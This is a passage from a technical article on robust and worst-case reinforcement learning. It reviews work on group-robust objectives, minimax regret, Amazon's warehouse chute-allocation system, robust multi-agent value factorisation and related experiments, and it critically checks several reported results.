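To evaluate a fixed policy, an algorithm can calculate the policy's visits, subtract the worst errors from the rewards, and apply the ordinary Bellman equation. Finding the best policy by greedy updates is harder, because a new policy has different visits and therefore a different worst case. Gadot and colleagues instead use policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps that increase the return. At each step, their algorithm uses the action values under the worst rewards for the current policy. For a broad range of budgets, they prove that the gap to the best policy shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Halving this bound takes twice as many steps, whereas halving the bound they cite for uncertain transitions takes 16 times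 as many.

The first tests used small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states. The rewards at test time had correlated errors, and each policy's score was its average return in the worst 5% of 1,000 draws. Policies trained with a budget shared across states scored higher than those trained with a separate budget for each state, and their scores depended less on the size of the budget. At any given α, part of this advantage may come from the comparison itself, because the method with separate budgets assumes an error of up to α in every state.

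For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues trained one network for the policy, one for its robust action values and one for the visits. They tested the method on a car that must climb a hill and a simulated four-legged robot. Each task penalised a certain range of actions or positions, and that range changed after training. When it changed a lot, the new method did better than both PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and domain randomisation, even though the latter had trained on varied penalties. The method also beat PPO when the penalty had not changed, so its advantage cannot come only from preparing for worse rewards. Gadot and colleagues note that similar penalties have improved ordinary performance in earlier work. The experiments support optimising the return directly, but they do not compare it with a robust target on the larger tasks.

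### When the transitions are uncertain too

The linear program works only if the same set of visits is valid in every group. If the groups have different transitions, a policy visits different states in each, and its return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantities.

The problem's difficulty depends on the form of the uncertainty. With a finite list of groups, evaluating a policy is still simple, but finding the best one is not. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, finding the best policy for an even blend of two MDPs with different transitions is already NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. The oracle in the algorithms of McMahan and colleagues has to solve this problem, so those algorithms are no longer fast.

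Evaluating even one policy in its worst case is NP-hard for general continuous sets of transitions, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes. Fast algorithms are usually possible if the opponent chooses transitions separately for each state, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that this can fail when rewards are also uncertain. If a reward depends on the next state, the opponent may control both the probability of reaching that state and the reward for reaching it. The expected reward contains the product of the two, and minimising it can be as hard as finding the largest set of mutually connected points in a network.

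Memory also becomes useful when transitions differ between groups. One example in the same text amounts to a choice between two doors. Door 1 opens only in group 1 and is worth 1, and door 2 opens only in group 2 and is worth 4. A wrong choice leaves the agent where it was, and each step of delay halves the reward. The best policy without memory tries door 1 about 87% of the time and guarantees a return of 0.93. An agent with memory can guarantee 1 by trying door 1 first and then door 2, because if door 1 stays shut, it can infer that it is in group 2.

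*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) develops this idea for agents that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward. The opponent chooses the transitions once and cannot change them. Under a condition that rules out irreversible mistakes, an agent that learns well under every possible set of transitions eventually earns the best worst-case average, but it may lose a lot of reward while it explores. Wang and Si therefore design a policy that starts with the best plan for a candidate worst case and tests whether the observed transitions fit it. If they don't, the agent switches to learning. This keeps the expected shortfall against the worst-case average below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

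Much recent work uses policy gradient, which needs the worst transitions for the current policy but not a robust Bellman equation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives these transitions in closed form for uncertainty sets that treat each state separately, and notes how little is known about the opponent for other sets. Wang and Si's review describes some progress. Li and colleagues can evaluate a policy's worst case for general sets, but this takes a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues found a family of coupled sets for which one version of the evaluation takes polynomial time. More recently, Satheesh and colleagues proved efficiency guarantees for general types of policy.

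The alternative is to accept a worst case that is too severe. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) replaces a coupled set of transitions with larger sets that an algorithm can handle state by state. The resulting guarantee remains valid but may be lower than necessary. According to *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a coupled set is narrower and less conservative, but the guarantee on the algorithm's regret may worsen with the set's distance from the nearest rectangular one.

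### Groups of people as groups of rewards

A group can also represent a person's preferences rather than a condition in the world. McMahan and colleagues imagine a competition for welding robots in which one judge cares about speed, another about power consumption and a third about precision, and any of them can eliminate a robot. If each judge's preferences form a reward function, the linear program finds the policy that maximises the lowest of the three judges' scores.

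Developers of language models face a similar problem when people disagree about which responses are good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses a separate reward model for each group of raters. According to *MPO* (2025), it then trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. The objective also penalises moving too far from the original model.

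This method uses both kinds of objective. It trains the reward models to minimise a prediction loss, since they are meant to predict, and the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward, since it is meant to satisfy the raters. The language model also samples its responses, so it can represent a mixture that a greedy policy could not.

Even with the right objective, the policy still depends on accurate reward predictions, which require good data from every group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the share of a minority among the raters and found that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for the minority as that share fell. It attributes this to inaccurate estimates of what the smaller group wants. It proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that data from the majority also improve the minority's reward model.

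*Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is the extreme case of a wider family of rules for combining rewards, so a developer can choose a rule between optimising only for the worst-off group and ignoring it.

### Is worst-case reward the right goal?

The storm example raised an objection to the maximin policy itself, which prepares for the storm alone. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this, and a designer can apply it to randomised policies as well as to single roads. Write J*(g) for the best return that any policy could earn in group g. The minimax-regret policy solves

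min over π of max over g of ( J*(g) − J(π,g) )

When the groups share known transitions, this needs almost no new method. The designer solves each group separately to find J*(g), then subtracts that constant from the group's return in the linear program. The objection is therefore about which returns to compare, and gives no reason to go back to minimising Bellman error.

Among the three roads, the best reward is 10 in group 1 and 9 in group 2. If the commuter takes A with probability p and C otherwise, his regret is 10(1 − p) in group 1 and 9p in group 2. Both regrets are about 4.74 when p = 10/19. Adding road B cannot lower the worst-case regret, because B's regrets of 6 and 5 both exceed 4.74.

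| Policy | Return in group 1 | Return in group 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: A with probability 9/19, otherwise C | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Minimax regret: A with probability 10/19, otherwise C | 5.26 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Always B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The two mixtures are almost the same here, but they differ more when the storm adds 100 minutes to every road in group 2. The maximin policy then always takes C, for returns of 0 and −91. The minimax-regret mixture does not change, and its returns are 5.26 and −95.74. Compared with the maximin policy, it is 4.74 minutes worse in the storm and 5.26 minutes better in the other group.

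Randomising can also help when the objective is to minimise regret. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies a regret criterion from the economist Charles Manski to medical and similar treatments. When the data don't show whether a treatment helps or harms, assigning it at random can balance the regret of giving a harmful treatment against the regret of withholding a helpful one.

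A defender of maximin can reply that regret depends on options nobody should take. Suppose a road D opens that saves 30 minutes in group 1 but adds 100 in group 2. If the commuter has to pick a single road, B had the smallest worst-case regret before D opened, at 6. With D open, the best reward in group 1 is 30, so B's regret there is 26 and A's is 20. Minimax regret now selects A instead of B, although neither road has changed. If he can randomise, the minimax-regret policy takes D on about 9% of mornings and A on the rest, and his average in group 2 falls from a saving of 4.26 minutes to a loss of 9.17. Opening D does not change the maximin policy. This difference between the criteria matters most when, as with the missed flight, harm begins below some absolute level.

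Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe minimax regret as less conservative than maximin. They prove that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard when the groups can differ in both transitions and rewards. They focus on cases where the group becomes known shortly before deployment, but the user can prepare only a few policies in advance. A rescue team, for instance, may have time to practise only two plans and learn which roads are blocked only on arrival. In all their tests, adding a second policy reduced the worst-case regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. A commuter who hears about the roadworks before leaving home needs only roads A and C to have the best road available in either group, so maximin and minimax regret then lead to the same choice.

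## The Amazon warehouse system for which the claim was made

A sorting warehouse has to divide its chutes among destinations while packages are still arriving, without knowing what pattern the day's arrivals will follow. Liu and colleagues at Amazon Robotics made their claim about Bellman error while training a policy for this task.

### Dividing chutes among destinations

Robots on the sorting floor collect packages and carry each one to a chute for its destination. A chute serves one destination at a time, but a busy destination can have many chutes. When a destination has too few, robots take the surplus to a recirculation chute, and those packages go through the system again. A chute becomes free for another destination once the vehicle it loads is full or due to leave.

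A fixed assignment of chutes to destinations works badly when package volume peaks. Shen, McClosky and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Large-Scale Robotic Warehouse Sortation Centers*, built a simulator in which one destination receives more than 3,000 packages in its busiest hour. A fixed assignment based on typical volumes gives that destination 11 chutes, which can process at most 1,100 packages in that time. They trained a policy to reassign 100 of the 440 chutes every hour. The policy left fewer packages unsorted than a fixed assignment or a rule that followed current demand.

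Liu and colleagues set out to make this system robust. Each destination is an agent. It observes how many of its packages have recirculated, how many chutes it has and how many are free, and then chooses between 0 and 10 new chutes. Its reward at each step is

r = −(packages in recirculation) − 2 × (new chutes)

so a new chute is worth taking only if it prevents more than two units of recirculation.

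With 120 destinations and 11 choices each, no network could list a value for every joint action. The system therefore uses the simplest form of value factorisation, in which the team's value is the sum of the agents' values:

Q(s,a) = sum over agents i of Q(i, sᵢ, aᵢ)

One network computes all the terms, taking the agent's number as an input. Each agent could take its own best action if chutes were unlimited, but the agents share M free chutes. An integer program (an optimisation over whole numbers) therefore chooses the joint action with the highest total value among those that use at most M chutes.

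Suppose three chutes are free. One destination's values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 new chutes are −50, −20, −10 and −8, and another's are −40, −25, −12 and −5. Each destination's value is highest with all three. The program gives one chute to the first and two to the second, which gives the highest total, −32. The budget is used only at this stage, so Shen and colleagues could change it from 100 chutes to 80 or 120 without retraining.

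Zhang, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Destination-to-Chutes Task Mapping Optimization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Robotic Sorting Systems*, object that the earlier system's simulator does not model robots moving and colliding, and that assignments are hard to change often in real warehouses because the work on the shipping floor below depends on them. They optimise a fixed assignment instead.

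### From past arrivals to a robust target

Liu and colleagues took four years of arrival data and sorted them into 21 groups by week. For each group, they estimated what share of a day's packages goes to each combination of destination and time. Each simulated day has a fixed number of packages, drawn according to these shares. The groups therefore differ in the pattern of arrivals but not in the total, so the method offers no specific protection against an unusually busy day.

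A future day may follow a blend of the groups. As with whole policies, the worst blend for one state and one joint action is always a single group, so finding it requires comparing 21 expected rewards. The worst group may differ between allocations. Liu and colleagues use the lowest of the 21 as the reward in the training target. This target applies the robust Bellman operator for the case where the groups differ only in rewards.

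They give a second reason for avoiding standard group DRO, besides the mismatch between Bellman error and reward. Shifting weight towards groups with high loss works well when the data stay the same, but here the data change with the policy, and the groups that do badly can change too. This makes reweighting harder in practice but doesn't prove that it must fail, since the algorithms of McMahan and colleagues also reweight the groups as new policies appear and still reach the maximin policy.

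### Predicting the worst group

Comparing 21 numbers is easy, but obtaining them means simulating the same step 21 times. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a contextual bandit, a learner that observes a situation, picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only. Here the situation is the state together with the joint action, and the options are the groups. The bandit looks for the group with the lowest reward. Training has three stages:

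1. An ordinary policy learns the task.
2. This policy runs in the simulator while the bandit picks a group at each step, usually the one with the lowest predicted reward and sometimes one at random. The simulator plays the step under that group, and the bandit's network learns to predict the reward.
3. The bandit stops learning, and a new policy trains with its help. After the policy chooses an allocation, the bandit picks a group, and the simulator supplies the reward and next state under that group for the training target.

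The bandit only selects the group, while the reward in the target comes from the simulator. If the bandit selects the wrong group, the expected reward is at least as high as in the true worst group. Its mistakes can therefore make the reward part of the target too high on average but never too low. The method also avoids the bias from taking the lowest of several noisy outcomes, because the bandit compares predicted averages.

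The bandit may still predict poorly under the robust policy, because it learns from states that the ordinary policy reaches, and the robust policy may reach others. In the large simulation, Liu and colleagues report prediction errors below 1% of the recirculation rate. The errors are larger in the first hour of the day, when many chutes are still free and the choice of group matters less.

### The small simulation

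The first test has 10 chutes, 20 destinations and nine groups. An episode lasts five hours and consists of ten steps, with 1,200 packages arriving in each. Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary and robust policies for 300 episodes each on the same nine groups. They also trained a version that picks the group at random, a version that simulates every group, and a separate ordinary policy for each group, which they tested only on that group.

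| Policy | Recirculation rate | Spread | Recirculated packages, out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% | ±2.35% | 259.02 |
| Random group | 1.56% | ±1.45% | 187.23 |
| Group chosen by the bandit | 0.56% | ±0.18% | 67.79 |
| Exhaustive search for the worst group | 0.55% | ±0.13% | 66.32 |
| Separate policy for each group | 0.53% | ±0.14% | 63.40 |

The bandit performs almost as well as an exhaustive search, and training with it converged in under 300 seconds, compared with at least 2,900 for the search. The bandit version improves on the ordinary policy by 1.60 percentage points. Changing groups at random accounts for 0.60 of those points, and targeting the worst group accounts for the other 1.00.

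These rates are averages over the groups, although the method is meant to improve the worst one. If the spread is the standard deviation across the nine groups, it implies that the recirculation rate in the worst group is at least 2.9% under the ordinary policy and at most 1.1% under the bandit version.

### The large simulation

The second test has 187 chutes, 120 destinations and the 21 groups from real data. An episode is an 11-hour day, and the policy assigns any free chutes every five minutes. On average over the groups, the robust policy's recirculation rate was 79.97% lower than the ordinary policy's, and its throughput, the number of packages sorted, was 5.62% higher. Separate policies for each group did somewhat better, lowering recirculation by 85.42% and raising throughput by 9.80%.

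Liu and colleagues also report that the robust policy reduced the number of recirculated packages by 33.64% on average. This figure is inconsistent with their results for the individual groups, which the next table lists by year.

| Source of the groups | Groups | Fall in recirculation rate | Fall in recirculated packages | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 | 93.19% to 95.90% | 92.55% to 95.67% | +19.50% to +35.69% |
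| Year 2 | 6 | 77.22% to 92.85% | 77.22% to 92.82% | +2.49% to +6.97% |
| Year 3 | 5 | 83.14% to 85.53% | 81.57% to 86.04% | +4.17% to +15.89% |
| Year 4 | 5 | 34.18% to 75.78% | 36.71% to 75.83% | −5.85% to +9.85% |

Recirculated packages fell by at least 36.71% in every group, so no average of the groups, weighted or not, can be 33.64%. The simple average is about 82%, close to the 80% reduction in the recirculation rate. For throughput, the simple average is about 10.2%, not 5.62%. The 80% reduction is therefore the headline figure that agrees best with the detailed results. The abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025, still gives an average reduction of 80%, but Liu and colleagues describe it as "up to 80%" in their summary for general readers.

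These figures are all relative because Amazon keeps the actual volumes confidential, so they don't show which group has the highest recirculation rate under either policy. But the rate fell by at least 34.18% in every group, so the highest rate among the groups must also have fallen by at least that much.

Unlike the small test, this comparison also favours the robust policy because that policy trained on all 21 groups, whereas the ordinary policy trained only on data from Year 4. In the other years, the ordinary policy faced patterns absent from its training data, so its poor results there may come from that gap as much as from its training target. Training an ordinary policy on all 21 groups would have separated the two explanations.

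On Year 4, the harder test for the robust policy, it recirculated fewer packages than the ordinary policy in every group, but in two of the five groups it also sorted fewer, by 0.99% and 5.85%. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower sorting numbers to the ordinary policy's training on Year 4 and to the robust policy's emphasis on robustness over throughput. They also tested the robust policy on arrivals that no blend of the 21 groups can produce, and it still recirculated less than ordinary policies did. The guarantee does not cover such arrivals, so this result is only empirical.

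Training with every group simulated at every step took about 924 hours, more than five weeks, on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors. Most of that time was spent running the simulator. With the bandit, each step simulated one group instead of 21, and training converged much faster.

### A new worst case every five minutes

Each group describes the arrivals of whole days, but the robust target uses whichever group is worst at each step. As in the example with two routes, it can combine events that never happen on the same day. Suppose a destination is busiest in the morning in one group and in the afternoon in another. The target accounts for both peaks, so the policy may hold chutes for a second peak that will not occur.

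The large simulation adds another complication. Packages that recirculate return at the next step, so the arrivals affect the next state as well as the reward. The operator that Liu and colleagues start from would then need two separate minima, one for the reward and one for the value of the next state:

min over g of R(s,a,g) + γ min over g of E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) in group g ]

They train with a single minimum over the sum:

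min over g of { R(s,a,g) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) in group g ] }

The second expression is never lower than the first, because it cannot take the reward from one group and the next state from another. It is arguably the better model, since any five minutes of arrivals have only one pattern, although Liu and colleagues treat it as an approximation. The expected value of the next state under a blend is also a weighted average of the groups' values, so a single group attains that minimum too. Liu and colleagues call the first expression intractable because it ranges over infinitely many blends, but the obstacle is the computation needed to simulate all the groups.

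The bandit introduces a further approximation because it predicts only the immediate reward. A group that causes little recirculation now may leave the warehouse in a worse state later, and the bandit's prediction doesn't include that effect. Liu and colleagues compared the worst-case returns from the bandit with those from an extensive search of states and actions, and report a relative error below 0.57%. The approximations seem to matter little in this simulator, but the result could differ in a task where the harm appears only after a delay.

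### The missing comparison

Liu and colleagues compare the robust target with ordinary training, random groups and separate policies, and their experiments show that it works well. None of the reported runs minimises the worst-group Bellman error, so the experiments don't show that this rejected objective works badly. Liu and colleagues support that claim by argument, and the three-roads example is enough to prove it. How much the choice of objective matters in a warehouse is still unknown.

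The small simulation would be a poor test of this because its separate policies beat the robust policy by only 0.03 percentage points, so a single policy can be nearly the best in every group. Minimising the worst-group error can also succeed under these conditions, provided that the data cover the actions evenly.

In this simulation's arrival formula, the share of packages for each destination follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the groups differ only in its centre, which ranges from −4 to 4. Destinations 1 to 10 are therefore the ten busiest in every group. One chute is enough for each, because the simulated vehicles never fill up. Giving each of these destinations a chute is the best allocation in every group and would recirculate at most 0.14% of packages. All the trained policies recirculate more than that on average, so either they did not learn this allocation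 or the simulator has features that the description omits.

If the groups agree on the best allocation, the robust target must have helped for some other reason. It may make mistakes easier to detect. By the same formula, leaving destination 8 without a chute causes about 54 packages per step to recirculate in the worst group, but only about 9 on average over the nine groups. A network that learns from worst-case rewards is therefore trained on a penalty six times as large, and can rank the allocations correctly despite larger errors in its estimates.

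A direct test would train two agents on the same groups with the same network, one using the robust target and the other using the worst-group Bellman error, and report each agent's return in its worst group. The large simulation is better suited to this test because separate policies have a clearer advantage there, which suggests that the groups favour different allocations.

Later users of the method have not run this test either. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) use the method as a baseline for their own robust targets in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, and another group has adapted it to traffic lights.

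### The method at traffic lights

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) simulate a grid of nine junctions based on central Athens, with one agent controlling the lights at each junction. Their groups are eight patterns of traffic demand, one from recorded trips in Athens and seven synthetic. Every ten minutes, a bandit algorithm observes the speed and density of traffic at each junction and chooses the demand for the next ten minutes to make vehicles wait as long as possible.

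This bandit blends traffic flows, while Liu and colleagues consider blends of probability distributions. Waiting times need not rise in proportion to traffic, so a blend of flows could in principle be worse than any single pattern. The bandit therefore outputs a weight for every pattern instead of picking one. The agents also learn differently, using PPO to raise their return under the difficult demand, with no robust target for action values. This makes the method closer to optimising worst-case return directly.

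Unlike Liu and colleagues, Pei and colleagues report results for the worst group. The longest average queue under any pattern was 105 vehicles with the ordinary controller and 51 with the robust one, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second. Queues were shorter under all eight patterns, and 42% shorter under a ninth, based on the city of Sioux Falls, that neither controller had seen in training. But the ordinary controller had trained only on evenly spread traffic, while the robust one started from that controller and trained further on the eight patterns. The gains therefore again combine the effects of more varied data and of preparing for the worst case.

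Pei and colleagues trained the bandit against the ordinary controller and then froze it, so, as they acknowledge, it selects the worst cases for that controller and not for the improved one. In their results, the Athens pattern produced the longest queues before retraining and the shortest afterwards, when one of the synthetic patterns became the worst. Liu and colleagues' bandit is less affected by this problem because it predicts the reward for a given state and allocation, and that reward doesn't depend on which policy chose the allocation.

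## Teams of agents that must share one worst case

In the Amazon warehouse, a central program compares all the destinations' values and picks the joint action. Many teams have no such coordinator at deployment, so each agent sees only its own part of the situation and acts alone. Designers can still train the agents together, using all their observations. In value factorisation, a network combines the agents' values into a joint action value during training and fits it to the team's reward. At deployment, each agent takes the action with the highest value by its own estimate.

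Letting each agent choose its own action works only if the agents' individual best actions together form a best joint action for the team. This condition is called the individual-global-max principle, or IGM. Qu and colleagues extend it to robust teams with DrIGM, which requires the agents' separate choices to form a joint action with the highest worst-case value.

### When each agent prepares for its own worst case

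Qu and colleagues give an example in which a simple way to make a team robust fails. The method treats each agent as if it were alone and replaces each of its values with the lowest value under any model that might hold, where a model is a complete set of transition probabilities.

Agents 1 and 2 each choose action a or b, once. In the joint action ab, agent 1 takes a and agent 2 takes b. One of two models holds, and they differ in where ab and ba lead. The team's values, leaving out a constant factor, are:

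| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Lower of the two | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The team should choose aa or bb, which are worth 0.7 under either model. Randomising cannot improve on this, because each of the four joint actions averages 0.7 if model 1 has probability 1/4.

Under each model, the team's value is the sum of one value per agent:

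| | Agent 1, action a | Agent 1, action b | Agent 2, action a | Agent 2, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the agents go by the lowest values, agent 1 prefers b and agent 2 prefers a. Together they choose ba, which is worth only 0.6 if model 2 holds.

The agents reject aa because their lowest values for it come from different models. Agent 1's lowest value is 0, under model 1, and agent 2's is 0.5, under model 2. These add up to 0.5, although the team gets 0.7 under either model. The robust target for the two-leg routes was wrong for a similar reason. It added bad legs from different groups, which can't occur together, though it combined them across steps rather than across agents.

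### One model for the whole team

Qu and colleagues address this by judging every agent's actions under the same model. They take the joint action with the highest worst-case value, find a model in the uncertainty set under which that action has its lowest value, and define each agent's robust values under that model. They state in Theorem 1 that these values satisfy DrIGM if the uncertainty set is rectangular and if, for each model in it, there are agent values that satisfy IGM.

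The proof needs a stronger condition, because it assumes that the best joint action under the chosen model also has the best worst case. This must be true if the chosen model is the worst one for every joint action, but it can be false if the model is the worst one only for the robust joint action. In the counterexample, models 1 and 2 tie at aa, so the definition allows either. Under model 1 the agents choose ba, with a worst case of 0.6, and under model 2 they choose ab, with a worst case of 0.4. Qu and colleagues report that their definition leads to aa or bb here, but to get aa they take agent 1's values from model 2 and agent 2's from model 1, so the agents no longer share a model.

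Rectangular uncertainty can provide the single worst-case model that the proof needs. A rectangular set that contains models 1 and 2 must also contain a model with model 1's outcome for ab and model 2's outcome for ba. That model is the worst one for all four joint actions, and its best joint actions are aa and bb. The theorem holds if the designer uses this model and its values satisfy IGM. Qu and colleagues remark that the other models then don't have to satisfy IGM.

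They also prove (Theorem 3) that if the test environment is in the uncertainty set, the robust joint values are never higher than the optimal joint values there. This gives a lower bound on what the best possible team could earn in that environment, not on what the trained team will earn. The trained team's guarantee comes from the earlier argument about the robust Bellman operator. If the values are exact and the agents' choices satisfy DrIGM, the team earns at least its robust value under every model in the set.

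Liu and colleagues' system already uses a shared worst case, since its bandit picks one group for the whole joint action.

### Three ways to combine the agents' values

Qu and colleagues apply their method to three existing architectures:

- VDN adds the agents' values, as the warehouse system does.
- QMIX passes the agents' values through a network with non-negative weights, so a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's value. A further network sets the weights according to the state of the whole environment.
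- QTRAN learns the joint value in a separate network. Two extra losses connect it to the agents' values. The sum of those values, plus a baseline for the state, should equal the joint value at the agents' greedy joint action and should be no lower than the joint value anywhere else.

Each structure ensures IGM for the joint values it represents, but it may be unable to represent the worst-case values. If the team's value is a sum of per-agent values, then the values of aa and bb must have the same total as those of ab and ba. In the counterexample, the worst-case values total 1.4 for aa and bb but 1.0 for ab and ba. The least-squares fit, with equal weight on each joint action, is 0.6 for aa, 0.5 for ab, 0.7 for ba and 0.6 for bb. The agents therefore choose ba again, even though every target was correct.

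QMIX cannot represent these values either. Agent 1 should prefer a when agent 2 takes a, and b when agent 2 takes b, but QMIX gives each agent a single ranking of its actions in each situation, whatever the other agent does. QTRAN's joint network can represent any joint values. But aa and bb are equally good here, so QTRAN's conditions can be met only if each agent values a and b equally. The agents would then need an agreed way to break the tie. If bb were worth 0.65 instead, QTRAN could single out aa.

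Worst-case values can also be easier to factorise than ordinary ones. In a second example from Qu and colleagues, the four joint actions of two agents have values of 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5 under the training model, and no sum of individual agent values reproduces all four. Under the worst model, every joint action has a value of 0.4, which is easy to write as such a sum.

### Two uncertainty sets and their training targets

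The training loss is the squared gap between the joint value and a robust target. Qu and colleagues use two kinds of uncertainty set, both centred on the training model. They assume that the worst state the environment can reach has a value of 0, such as when a robot falls and cannot get up.

With a contamination set, an opponent takes over the transition with probability ρ, as in Wang and Zou's method. Since the opponent's favourite state is worth 0, the target becomes

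r + γ (1 − ρ) Q(s′,a′)

where a′ combines the agents' greedy actions in the next state. This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor, so robust training of this kind amounts to training a more short-sighted team.

With a total-variation set, the opponent can move up to ρ of the probability from any next states to any others. It does the most harm by moving probability from the best next states to the worst one. The target is

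r + γ × max over η of E[ (1 − ρ) η − max(η − Q(s′,a′), 0) ]

where η acts as a cap on the next-state values. An extra network learns η for each state and joint action.

Suppose that four next states are equally likely and worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, and that ρ is 0.25. Their average is 7. The contamination set takes a quarter off every value, which lowers the average to 5.25. The total-variation set instead replaces the 10 with a 0, which lowers the average from 7 to 4.5. The formula also gives 4.5, at η = 8.

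### Heating a building in another climate

Qu and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of building temperature control. Each agent sets the heating or cooling of one zone every five minutes for a day. It observes the temperature of its own zone, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunlight and occupants. The team loses reward for using energy and for missing the target temperatures.

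The ordinary and robust teams trained on days 1 to 200 of Tucson's weather. One test used days 400 to 600 in Tucson, so only the season changed. Another used the same days in New York, whose climate differed most from Tucson's among the six cities in the study. Qu and colleagues also extended Liu and colleagues' method to all three architectures and trained it on five cities, including Tucson but not New York. Each score is an average over five training runs, and a perfect return would score 1.

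| Test and method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New season: ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| New season: Liu and colleagues' method | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| New season: total-variation set | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| New season: contamination set | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| New season and city: ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New season and city: Liu and colleagues' method | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
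| New season and city: total-variation set | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| New season and city: contamination set | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

The total-variation set had the highest score in every column of both tests, but most of its leads were small. When only the season changed, it beat ordinary training by 0.021 with both VDN and QMIX and by 0.045 with QTRAN. In New York, it led by 0.187 with VDN, about three times the standard error of the difference. It led there by 0.042 with QMIX and 0.079 with QTRAN, about one standard error or less, so with only five runs, these two leads could be due to chance.

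Every reward in this task is negative, so all values are below 0 and a state worth 0 would be the best one rather than the worst. Multiplying a next-state value of −100 by 0.9 gives −90, which makes the target more optimistic. The total-variation target, with the best choice of η, is also at least as high as the ordinary one. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would make 0 the worst value, as intended. Qu and colleagues describe such a shift for the scores they report, but not for the rewards in training. If the agents trained on the negative rewards, caution about bad outcomes cannot explain the gains.

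A shorter planning horizon might explain them instead. The discount factor in these tests was about 0.997 per step, so a reward one hour ahead keeps about 96% of its value. With a contamination level of 0.1, it keeps 27%. A shorter horizon can make values easier to learn. It could also explain why robust training sometimes improved results even in the training environment, which Qu and colleagues attribute to better handling of the errors that arise when agents see only part of the situation and act separately.

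### Why unseen conditions are a different test

These scores are weak evidence of whether Liu and colleagues' method achieves its aim, a high return in the worst of its training groups. Measuring that would mean running every team in all five training cities and comparing each team's lowest return. The table instead gives average returns for Tucson and for New York, in a season that no team had trained on.

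The two kinds of test can rank policies in opposite orders. Road B is the best single road for a commuter who knows that the city will dig up either road A or road C. If the city digs up road B instead, B ranks last in a test under that condition. The commuter's list of groups would then be incomplete, but B would still have the highest worst-case reward of any single road across the groups on that list.

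The comparison in Tucson also favours teams that trained only there. Liu and colleagues' method had to find one policy for five climates, which partly explains why it scored 0.624 there with VDN, against 0.877 for ordinary training. In New York, where none of the teams had trained, it scored 0.624 and the total-variation set scored 0.627, a difference far smaller than the standard error. With QMIX and QTRAN, however, Liu and colleagues' method scored below ordinary training even in New York.

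Qu and colleagues also ran a test in which only the city changed. Their robust teams did better than both alternatives. The returns of Liu and colleagues' method varied little from city to city, which is to be expected because five of the six cities were training groups for that method. Qu and colleagues chose ρ by checking results in Tampa and Honolulu, two of the test cities, so the robust teams also had some advance information.

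The extended method also differs from the warehouse version. In the building tests, the bandit's network estimates the worst-case reward, but the training episodes come from randomly drawn cities. A target can therefore combine the worst reward from one climate with the next state from another, whereas in the warehouse both come from the same group. Climate mainly affects how temperatures change, so the bandit's focus on immediate rewards may also be more harmful in the building tests.

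### Too much robustness in StarCraft

The second set of experiments used a combat scenario from the computer game StarCraft II, in which a team of three fights five enemies. During testing, Qu and colleagues added random noise to each agent's observations of the enemies' positions. They used only the contamination set, with VDN and QMIX, and left out QTRAN because earlier work had found that it performs poorly in this game.

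Small values of ρ raised the share of battles won under noise. As ρ increased, the gain grew and then shrank, and large values harmed performance. Qu and colleagues conclude that a large uncertainty set makes the team too cautious. This may be because ρ reduces the discount factor in the target formula, so a large value leads the agents to ignore the later part of the battle, when they win or lose it.

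### Agents with separate interests

Agents that share one reward must also plan for the same worst case. Self-driving cars from different owners, by contrast, each have their own reward, and a change in the environment that harms one car may help another. No single joint action is best for all of them, so researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

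In 2020, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, added an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the worst rewards or transitions for each agent. They were building on robust Markov games, a model from operations research. If only the rewards are uncertain, the robust value of agent i in state s is

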